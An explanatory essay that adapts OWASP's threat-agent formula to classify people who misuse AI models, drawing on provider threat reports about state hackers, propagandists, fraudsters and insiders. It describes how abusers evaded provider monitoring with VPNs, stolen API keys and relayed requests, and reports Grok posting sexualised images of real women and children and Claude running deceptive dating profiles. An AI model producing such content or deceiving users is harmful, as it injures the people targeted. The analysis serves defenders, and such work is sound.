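# Classifying people who misuse frontier AI by capabilities, intentions and past activities

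## The threat-agent formula and the list of attackers that came with it

In computer security a threat agent, or threat actor, is a person, a group or some other entity that could cause harm. Security staff sort these actors into classes so that they can decide whom to defend against, and how. Companies that run general-purpose AI models now have a sorting problem of a similar kind. Most of their customers want help with letters, essays and code, and a few use the same models to defraud people or break into computers. Such misuse is deliberate use of a model to harm someone, or to break the law or the provider's rules in a harmful way. (The provider is the company that runs the model and gives others access to it.)

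The formula "Threat Agent = Capabilities + Intentions + Past Activities" describes the people responsible for a computer security threat. It comes from the wiki of the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation that publishes free guidance on secure software. The formula came with a list of seven kinds of attacker.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and agents

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets standards for the web, gives current definitions of the basic terms. A threat is a circumstance, event or action that could have a negative impact. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can exploit, either in an asset (anything of value) or in the controls that protect it. The threat actor is the entity the threat comes from. Suppose a shop's website has a flaw that lets any visitor read its customers' card numbers. The flaw is the vulnerability,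 theft of the numbers is the threat because it would harm the cardholders, and the thief is the threat actor.

People easily confuse threats with threat agents. OWASP's wiki once redirected readers from "threat" to its entry on threat agents. On that entry's discussion page, *Category talk:Threat Agent*, a reader objected that an agent is a cause and a threat is the event it brings about. An editor agreed and blamed the redirect on a page move. A contributor to OWASP's *Category talk:Threat* also wanted to keep probability out of the definition of a threat, arguing that a threat is the bad event and likelihood belongs to risk. This matters for the formula because describing an agent doesn't establish how likely that agent is to act.

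### The seven categories and where they came from

The formula and the list appear together in Saylor Academy's *System Fundamentals For Cyber Security/Cyber Threats and Defenses*, a course text that reproduces OWASP's material. The text takes a wide view of what an agent is. A computer operator who types the wrong command qualifies, and so does a squirrel that chews through a data cable. OWASP's categories are nearly as wide:

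- Non-target specific: computer viruses, worms, trojans and logic bombs. (A worm copies itself from machine to machine, a trojan hides in a program that looks harmless, and a logic bomb goes off when some condition is met.)
- Employees: people "who are annoyed with the company", whether they are staff, contractors, maintenance workers or security guards.
- Organized crime and criminals: people after information that they can turn into money, such as card numbers, bank accounts or intellectual property. They often make use of insiders.
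- Corporations: firms engaged in "offensive information warfare or competitive intelligence", partners and competitors among them.
- Human, unintentional: accidents and carelessness.
- Human, intentional: insiders and outsiders.
- Natural: floods, fires, lightning, meteors and earthquakes.

The formula fits only part of this list. A flood has no intentions, and the people in the category for accidents intended nothing.

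The list is easier to date than the formula. Shostack's textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014) quotes the seven categories word for word from a 2012 OWASP page, without the formula. OWASP's *Threat agent template*, a blank form for adding an agent to the wiki, is older. OWASP last revised it on 20 June 2008, a year after Intel's *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (2007) catalogued 22 types of agent. The form refers readers to a category page for threat agents, so such a page probably existed by then, though it may not have included the formula.

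In its form, OWASP told contributors to discuss the size, motivation, capabilities and opportunity of each agent. Capabilities are in the formula too, and motivation is close to intentions, but the form omits past activities, the formula's third term. OWASP's method for rating risks also omits them. It uses the same four factors as the form under slightly different names: skill level, motive, opportunity and size. OWASP's Top 10, a ranking of security risks in web applications, leaves out the agent altogether. According to OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017), the ranking method "does not take the likelihood of the threat agent into account". OWASP therefore left no rule for scoring past activities.

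### What the plus signs mean

The mildest reading of the equation treats the plus sign as "and", which makes it a checklist for describing an agent by what it can do, what it wants and what it has done. That is hard to object to, whereas literal addition makes no sense because skills and wishes can't be added together. But analysts who use such formulas tend to score the terms as well, and then it matters how they combine the scores.

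OWASP's rating method estimates likelihood by averaging eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9. Four describe the threat agent and four describe the vulnerability. In the worked example, the scores are 5, 2, 7, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 2, which average 4.375, and OWASP labels this a medium likelihood. The second score, 2, is for motive. Changing it to 0 lowers the average only to 4.125, so an attacker with no motive would be rated almost as likely to attack.

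Intelligence analysts multiply instead. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces their rule to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma". Singer's version, on page 94, was:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

The paper was about disarmament in the Cold War. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, so a state can remove a perceived threat by working on weapons or on intentions. Singer proposed to work on the weapons, by moving them into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough remarks that the threat eventually disappeared because the intent did, when the Soviet Union fell. Defence analysts still use the rule, usually as "capability times intent". The short form leaves out that Singer was describing one side's estimates of the other's capability and intent,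 either of which can be wrong.

This example uses invented people and scores, on OWASP's scale of 0 to 9. The first person is a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The tester has broken into many systems, always with permission. The second is a beginner who wants to hurt someone and has never tried before.

| Invented actor | Capabilities | Intentions | Past activities | Sum of all three | Capabilities × intentions | All three multiplied |
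|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester, no hostile intent | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile beginner, clean record | 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 |

Adding the scores makes the tester, a harmless expert, twice as threatening as the person who means harm. The tester's average is 6, where OWASP's "high" band begins. Singer's product reverses the order and sensibly gives the tester zero. The last column is odd because it includes past activities as a third factor in the product, so every first offender scores zero, however able and hostile.

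So past activity makes more sense as evidence about capabilities and intentions than as a third term in the formula, since it doesn't work like the other two under either rule. A record of successful fraud shows that a person can commit fraud and was once willing to. A record of authorised break-ins shows that a person can break in, but not whether they would do so without permission.

Multiplication can also mislead. If an analyst scores intention at zero because a request looked innocent, the product is zero whatever the other scores are, whereas a sum would still count them. A provider that sees a few lines of text from a stranger can easily make that mistake. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards institute, avoids choosing between a sum and a product. It has organisations judge adversaries by intent, capability and targeting, but prescribes no algorithm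 for combining the values. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* similarly uses intent, capabilities and access to targets. In both, the third factor concerns the actor's reach or choice of victim, whereas in OWASP's formula it is the actor's history.

Even capability, which looks like the simplest term, has caused disagreement. In 2018, contributors to the talk page for OWASP's rating method argued over whether more skill should raise or lower an attacker's score, in what one of them called an "edit war". One side thought a more skilled attacker was obviously a bigger risk. The other side pointed out that if someone with no technical skill can carry out an attack, almost anybody can, so the attack is more likely. The first side answered that this is a fact about the vulnerability and belongs under "ease of exploit". That seems right for a website, but less clearly right when an AI model can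 supply the skill an attacker lacks, because the ease of the attack then depends on which tools the attacker can reach.

### The model as tool, not target

OWASP wrote the formula for a defender that owns what is under attack, suffers the loss and can repair the weakness. Just before the formula, OWASP asks readers to work out who has a reason to "exploit the assets of a company" and what damage they could do to the company by exploiting them.

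When someone misuses an AI model, those roles belong to different parties. Suppose a fraudster has a chatbot write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings. The model is the tool, and the victims are the pensioners, who may never have heard of the provider. The provider is only a supplier, roughly like a firm that rents out vans, and nobody has broken into its systems. The weakness is in the pensioners' trust or their bank's checks. The provider can't fix either of these, and it can't see the money move.

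OWASP's rating method also gives priority to the impact on the business, which it measures by financial damage, reputation damage, non-compliance and privacy violations. In its worked example, the technical impact is high, at 7.25, but the business impact is only 2.25, so OWASP rates the overall severity as low. A provider that scored the pensioner fraud this way could give a low rating to a serious crime because the provider doesn't bear the loss.

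Saylor Academy lists misuse among the things an agent can do to an asset, but by this it means unauthorised use, such as running a pornography service from a compromised server. That definition covers someone who sends requests with a stolen API key (the secret string that identifies a paying customer whenever software calls the model). It doesn't cover a fraudster who pays for the account, because the provider has authorised the access and objects only to the purpose.

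Some security guidance does address this problem. NIST includes "threats directed through organizations against other organizations" among the things to identify. W3C recommends that designers ask who is affected by a technology without using it, and how it could harm them. OWASP's *Making Use Cases for Known Threat Agents*, a one-paragraph page, comes closest to the provider's problem. It advises developers to list the known agents, list how each would like to use the system, and check whether the system's existing functions already allow it. In a general-purpose model they often do, because the function that drafts a polite letter for a bank will also draft one for somebody pretending to be the bank. Such requests are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

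Some attackers still target the AI provider's own property, and the formula fits them without adjustment. They include thieves who want to copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and competitors that train a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission, a technique known as distillation.

### How people reach a model

What a provider can learn about an actor depends on how the actor accesses the model. The most familiar way is a chat account on the provider's website or app. The provider can see the conversation, the sign-up details and technical traces such as the network address, and it can close the account. It still does not know who is typing, because one person can open several accounts and several people can share one.

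Programmers use the API, the interface through which software calls the model, and each call carries an API key that identifies the customer to the provider. The provider sees the requests, but the sender may be that customer, a program that runs unattended, or someone who stole the key.

Many people use a model only through another company's product, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool. The provider sees that company as a single customer, whose traffic may mix requests from thousands of people. The company may know who these people are, but the provider depends on it to pass on any information about them.

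With an open-weight model, there is no such traffic. Anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used and has no account to close. If anyone observes the actor, it is someone other than the developer.

### When a classification is worth having

Attacker lists have a mixed record even in the setting they were made for. Shostack, who reprints OWASP's list beside several others, warns that many projects have failed because such models are hard to build, and offers the lists partly so that readers can "fail faster". Shostack also reports that a scheme from the telecoms company Verizon "may be better for categorizing incidents than predicting them". A classification of people who misuse AI could easily have the same weakness, because an analyst can fit nearly anyone into a category after an investigation and an arrest. Intel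 (2015) set a more useful aim for its own classes, which was to help predict what a member might do to cause harm "before it happens".

A classification works well for a provider if the provider can place an actor in it before the harm occurs, using information the provider can see, and if the placement changes what the provider should do. The provider might refuse a request, watch an account more closely, ask for identification, close the account, alert the police or leave the customer alone.

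A category can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a provider could reliably tell whether a request for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, came from an organised gang or a lone teenager. If it would close the account either way, the distinction doesn't affect that decision, though it might affect whom the provider calls afterwards. Whether an employee is planning sabotage or doing maintenance would change the response completely, but both may use the same words to ask how to delete a company's old backups.

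## Who is known to have attempted misuse

Most public knowledge about people who misuse AI models comes from the providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ investigators who look for abuse, close accounts and write up some of what they find. Their cases include many criminals, a few companies, state hacking groups, state propaganda bodies and people acting alone for a political cause. Of these, OWASP's list has categories only for criminals and companies. It also has no category for private individuals who use a model against other private individuals, and the best evidence about them comes from outside the providers. OWASP's "human, intentional" covers all of these groups and nearly every other deliberate attacker, so it doesn't help a provider tell them apart.

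### The company reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The actors include suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Only one case, which involved distillation, used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

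OpenAI publishes more often. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes seven operations: two scams, an apparent attempt from China to gather information on Americans, and four covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted about American technology policy, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes one more campaign in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* adds a Russian and an Iranian campaign in October. Together, the four reports cover twelve operations, nine of them covert influence. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024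 and October 2025, according to its earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Google writes mainly about hacking. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools. The September edition covers events since May. According to CyberInsider, it draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant (Google's incident-response business), Google's long-running tracking of known attackers, and activity that Google's platforms detected. Google can therefore learn about an attack that ran on a rival's model from traces in the victim's network, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mostly start from their own customers' traffic.

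### State hacking groups

State hackers appear throughout Google's series. FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* (2026), a blog's summary of the February edition, counts seven state-sponsored groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that used Gemini in late 2025. Together, they used it at every stage of an attack. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that by May, Google had found that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI to find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploits them.

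Google can name such groups partly because it was tracking many of them before they used AI. Attribution, which means linking observed activity to a particular person, group or state, is much easier when investigators already have records of the attacker. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects a set of ChatGPT accounts with two groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. Investigators have no such records for a state group that has never been caught, and its accounts may look like those of ordinary programmers.

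The operators in one of Anthropic's cases are hard to classify as a state group or private individuals, even though the company learned a good deal about them. They spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates in a computing school. One of the two had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for an offensive hacking job. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. It also ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to collect public material from sources that included American military and government websites. Anthropic calls this espionage and considers the collection consistent with state intelligence priorities, but the published case does not name any agency that employed the students. They may have been state contractors, or they may have been building a portfolio to show employers.

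The evidence is weaker for the accounts that sought information on Americans. OpenAI observed that the users wrote in Simplified Chinese, which is standard on the mainland, though they claimed in emails to be from a consulting firm in Hong Kong, where people typically write Traditional Chinese. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. This is decent evidence that the users were in China, but it doesn't establish that they worked for the Chinese government.

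### State propaganda bodies

Other government users in the reports produce articles, broadcast scripts and social media posts and conceal their source, rather than breaking into systems. Anthropic closed three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian propaganda institutions, including the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization. The users had Claude, Anthropic's model, write campaign plans, doctrine manuals and profiles of invented people. Because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, they used VPNs and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their institutions and roles in the chat.

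Anthropic's influence cases also illustrate why the number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of people:

| Operation | Accounts removed | Who was behind it | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | 1 | A Russian-speaking organiser linked to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner Group | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, an outside research project |
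| About 70 fake news sites | 1 | A French advertising agency | Investigations already under way in the region |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | 1 | A Turkish technology company | Internal detection |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | 4 | Individuals who supplied the outlets | Internal detection |
| Iranian state propaganda | 3 | People in or working for three institutions | Internal investigation |
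| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 29 | One person | Internal investigation |

The Bangladeshi operation had far more accounts than the others, though Anthropic found only one person in it. The French agency used a single account to supply articles to its 70 sites, and more than 250 fake commenters on X then spread them.

A provider may also see only a small part of what a state is doing. In February OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit internal status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. The reports suggested that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models run on the organisation's own machines. OpenAI found online posts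 consistent with some of the tactics, but it relied largely on what the user had written to judge the size of the effort.

Some of the organisations in these reports dispute what the companies say about them. In August OpenAI banned accounts, very likely Russian, that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an address in Israel. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. It also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected with the Russian users. Fortune (2026) reported that the institute defended its legitimacy as a think tank. Fortune also found that one listed author hadn't known the site was using her name, and that some listed experts had died before the institute existed. These findings support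 the charge of deception but don't establish who in Russia was responsible.

The Russian campaign in OpenAI's October report also operated behind an invented institution, a "Social Research Center" concerned with Indians in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the campaign hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI saw signs of a connection to Politology, the organisation that Anthropic linked to the radio propaganda in the Central African Republic, so adding up the two companies' cases may count one organisation twice. It is also unclear whether to count the hired researchers, who helped the campaign in good faith. OpenAI makes a related point about scam workers in Cambodia, some of whom may be victims of trafficking.

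### People acting alone for a cause

In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, by Anthropic's count. The hacker stole about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacker also built a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of stolen data that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

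This campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from other customers, so the hacker would at first have looked like those customers to Anthropic. The market for such access is growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* cites Google's finding that the price of compromised AI accounts on criminal marketplaces more than doubled in 2026.

The Bangladeshi operator, by contrast, used many accounts. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to have Claude invent news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories, all favourable to the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The output was meant for livestreams aimed at rural viewers who read little. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for any of it, so the operator counts as a lone individual. Evidence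 of payment could change that label.

Both people did work that would once have suggested a team, and neither one's account looked as if a single person was using it. Investigators find out late, if at all, how many people are behind a case.

### Private individuals and the Grok images

The company reports contain few cases of people using a model to hurt someone they know. Anthropic's seven areas of harm include no separate heading for stalking, domestic abuse or planned violence, and none of the twelve OpenAI operations from 2026 involves such misuse. This is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because someone who has a chatbot draft threats to a former partner may leave just one short conversation, with no malware or network of accounts for an investigator to notice. If the case comes to light, it will probably be because the victim went to the police or a charity.

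The best-measured misuse by ordinary people became known because it happened in public. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photograph and it would post the result publicly. From late December 2025, huge numbers of users asked it to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Interest rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

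Two groups have estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and then checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimate that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group counted 12,995 of these, or 65%, as sexualised, and scaled that up to about three million out of 4.6 million. The group's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The group also used a broad definition of "sexualised", which includes a person in swimwear.

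The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from them a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 by chance, even if the group classified every image correctly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The harm was serious whatever the exact number, but that wording is too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of a range and the group's definition of "sexualised" may be wider than the legal definition of abuse material.

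These are all counts of images, so they don't measure how many people made the requests. One user can ask for a single picture or for hundreds. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the Center also did not assess how many of the people pictured had consented. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers and others appeared to be everyday users of X, but it is unknown whether they knew the people who targeted them. The sudden rise suggests that many of the requesters were not practised offenders, because too few of those probably arrived in one week to multiply Grok's output by fourteen. More likely, many people joined in because the tool was free, easy to use and readily available.

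On 8 January, X limited image requests on its site to paying users, and about a week later it said it would stop Grok's account there from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues note that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Outsiders can't sample those images, so neither estimate includes them.

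### Why some actors show up and others don't

Anthropic says that it publishes the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". A fraudster who uses a chatbot to polish the same begging letter that many others send is unlikely to appear in such a report, however much money the victims lose.

A company can only publish cases it has found, and it most easily finds the kinds of abuse it has prepared to look for. Anthropic trains its detection systems to recognise signs of influence operations and feeds the findings of each investigation back into those systems. This is sensible because banned users often return. But it also means that the cases in one report help determine the cases in the next, while kinds of abuse that nobody has investigated contribute no findings.

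Careless people are easier to catch and much easier to identify. The Iranian propagandists named their own institutions. OpenAI says some users in a Cambodian scam network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement pasted in the organisation's internal reports. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent people who talk about their work.

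Outside help also affects which cases companies find. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who specialise in the Wagner Group, and few other actors have a research group devoted to them. Google relies on Mandiant, which brings in a different set of cases because its clients are organisations that have discovered a break-in and can pay for an investigation, rather than individuals who have lost savings to fraud.

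### What the cases can show about proportions

The four OpenAI reports from 2026 describe twelve operations, nine of which were covert influence campaigns, but that doesn't mean three quarters of the people who misuse ChatGPT are propagandists. Similarly, four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report probably came from China (OpenAI, 2025). This would be a fair estimate of China's share of misuse only if OpenAI were equally likely to find and publish a case from any country, and there is no reason to think it is.

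A hypothetical example shows how far a company's published cases can differ from the actual mix of actors. Suppose 1,000 fraud networks and 10 state operations use its model in the same year. The company finds and publishes five of the fraud networks, because they are small and look alike, and eight of the state operations, because it has a team that looks for them. State operations then make up 62% of the cases in its report, although they are only 1% of the actors.

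Trends in the number of published cases are also hard to interpret. If a company publishes twice as many cases this year as last, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. The hackers in Google's reports and the propagandists in OpenAI's reflect what each company looks for at least as much as who uses Gemini and who uses ChatGPT.

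Anthropic reports that most of the influence-operation content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. This may understate the reach these operations could have had, because Anthropic says it often catches them while they are still being built, before they have had time to find an audience. The operations with the widest reach in Anthropic's cases already had an audience through state radio and television.

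The cases can show that a kind of actor exists. One well-documented state propagandist is enough to show that state propagandists use these models. The cases can also set minimums. The French-speaking hacker entered 14 organisations with a model's help, so the most that one person has entered this way is at least 14. Counting the cases gives a minimum number of networks too, if no organisation is counted twice. The cases can't show that a group is absent or small.

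The estimates for Grok do give a proportion, because the Center sampled images at random from a known total. About 65% of the images that Grok posted in those days were sexualised by the Center's definition. No comparable sample exists for private conversations with a chatbot, which outsiders can't see. Police, court and charity records could fill part of the gap, but they would also be incomplete, because a person who receives a threatening letter usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it.

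## Employees, criminals, corporations and worms: the listed categories tested

Four of OWASP's seven categories have rough counterparts among the people and organisations that misuse AI models: employees, organised crime, corporations and non-target-specific agents such as worms. OWASP wrote all four for a company defending its own computers, whereas an AI provider needs categories that help it decide how to respond to a customer. The category for corporations is more useful for this than its short definition suggests. The category for employees is harder to apply because it is unclear whose employees it covers.

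### Employees of the AI company

In 2012 this category meant disgruntled staff and contractors. The company they harmed also employed them, so it could watch them at work, cancel their passes or try to settle the grievance, which it couldn't do with strangers. Intel suggested counselling for a disgruntled employee before the situation became harmful.

AI companies can have insiders of this kind too. On 9 October 2026 the US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden a recorder in a conference room used by the company's executives. The charge, set out in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), is using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, and it carries a maximum sentence of five years. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)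 from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

Much of the evidence is the kind an employer would hold. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, and security staff found a second recorder in the engineer's bag. The complaint also alleges that the engineer had used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, calendars and executive locations.

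The complaint also cites a chatbot account linked to the engineer's spouse, from which someone allegedly asked how to build a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypt a memory card. Kanchwala notes that the department's announcement mentions no charge against the spouse. The company running the chatbot could easily have taken this for a hobby project, because it couldn't tell from a question about building a recorder where the device would go.

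OWASP's description of an annoyed employee may not fit the case. Prosecutors have raised the possibility that the engineer stole trade secrets or worked for the Saudi government, which they say originally paid for one-way flights home for the engineer's family. The defence says the prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence for either theory. The prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). A judge granted bail of $1 million on 24 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia. The trial is due to start in January 2027, and neither guilt nor motive has been proven.

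An earlier case would fit two of OWASP's categories. In March 2024 the Department of Justice announced the indictment of a Google engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied trade secrets about AI to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. If so, the engineer was an employee of one company while working with others.

Classifying someone as an employee clearly changes what an AI company can do. The company can limit who enters a room or copies a file, and it can dismiss people, as OpenAI dismissed the engineer on the day of the arrest. But these measures protect the company's own secrets. Neither engineer is accused of misusing a model to harm an outsider, so the category is useful here mainly because the AI company is again the target.

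### Insiders at other companies

Suppose a bank pays for an AI assistant and gives 10,000 employees access. One of them uses it to pick out elderly customers with large balances and draft convincing letters to them. This person is an insider to the bank, but the provider receives the requests from the bank's account, and they may look just like the bank's normal business.

The label would affect how the provider responds in this case. It might close the account if it thought the bank itself was running the fraud. If it knew that a single employee was responsible, it would do better to warn the bank, which has personnel records and can see who sent each request. Closing the account would cut off 9,999 other people. But the provider may need the bank's help to find out whether the bank or an employee is responsible. None of the cases in Anthropic's September report involves an employee using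 an employer's AI account against that employer. Such cases may exist, but the employer would probably find out first and would have little reason to publicise them.

The employees who do appear in that report were mostly helping their employers. Anthropic found that one, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was using Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods to Russian buyers. In briefings to a director, the manager openly described the aim as getting around European trade controls. Another user worked for a Russian state-owned media outlet and had Claude prepare captions and scripts for broadcast. A disgruntled colleague in either office might have exposed the work. A provider that looked for disgruntled employees would miss people who misuse a model because their job requires it.

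Employees can also harm their employers by accident. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company disclosed internal code and working passwords while building an internal system with what appeared to be Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot was silently passing requests on to Claude, so the material reached Anthropic. OWASP would put this under "human, unintentional", although the engineer was also an employee.

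North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false identities make the word "insider" even harder to apply. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described such workers using Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the work for American technology companies. Their wages helped fund the North Korean government. Anthropic judged that many of them could not have done the jobs without Claude.

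A worker of this kind is at once an employee of the company that hired them, an agent of a foreign state and an ordinary outside customer of the AI provider. Their requests for help with code would look much like any other programmer's. They also have good reason to seem content, since the scheme earns money as long as they keep the job. If the provider identifies one, it can close the account and tell the employer, which can stop the wages and cut off access to its systems. The useful fact for the provider is therefore that the worker is using a false identity, which the category "employee" does not convey.

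### Criminals, and how organised they are

OWASP describes criminals as wanting information they can turn into money, which still fits many people who use AI models to break into companies. The word "organised" is harder to apply because it suggests a gang with leaders, shared tools and a division of labour.

ShinyHunters is a hacking collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several clusters of Claude users that it suspects are affiliates, and it tracks them together as GTG-50014. The clusters had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of the same operation.

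One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The results, sorted into more than 100 types, went to a Telegram group. The same person was building an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a web address that imitated the French national police. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

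The operators took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. They also reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

The affiliates followed a similar sequence: obtain a working password or key, find the customer data, copy it and demand payment. This gives Anthropic's conclusion some support, but the sequence is a fairly obvious way to make money from a break-in, so unconnected criminals could arrive at it independently. Evidence that the affiliates shared profits, gave each other orders or split up the targets would be stronger. From what Anthropic has published, ShinyHunters looks more like a brand or a loose franchise than a traditional gang.

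AI also removes one of the reasons for criminals to organise. In 2012, a criminal who wanted to search a million apps, run a shop and break into companies would probably have needed several partners. The French-speaking affiliate seems to have done much of this alone. If that becomes common, a large operation will no longer be good evidence that many people are behind it.

Classifying someone as a "criminal" helps a provider predict what they will do next. Intel expected its profit-seeking "Mobster" class to take only what they could easily turn into cash. The suspected affiliates usually went straight for customer databases, and when the victim was a software supplier, they often went on to its clients. A provider that catches such an intrusion early therefore knows whom to warn. Classifying the affiliates as "organised" is less useful. They had separate tools, so banning one would not necessarily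 disable another, and a provider could watch for the shared sequence without knowing who belonged to the group.

Even the criminal label can be hard to apply while an attack is under way. One affiliate claimed that two of the companies it had broken into and extorted had paid it $2,000 and $5,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. If the claim is true, the affiliate was both a paid helper and an extortionist to these companies, and could have shown a provider genuine proof of the bounty work.

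### A scam run as a business

Anthropic's main fraud case looks much more like organised crime, and it also looks like a company. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. They exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users bought coins in the app to pay for more matches and messages.

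The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio hired by invitation to do things that Claude couldn't, such as video calls. For text conversations, a different AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid these workers for each message, call and social media follow. Some may have understood the whole scheme, while others may have thought they had an unusual customer-service job, so "criminal" may not describe everyone who took part.

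OWASP's definition fits this scam only loosely. The studio used a legitimate-looking product to deceive the public rather than attacking a company, and it did not have to steal and sell information because the victims paid directly. OWASP had little reason to consider this type of crime when it was advising companies on how to protect their websites.

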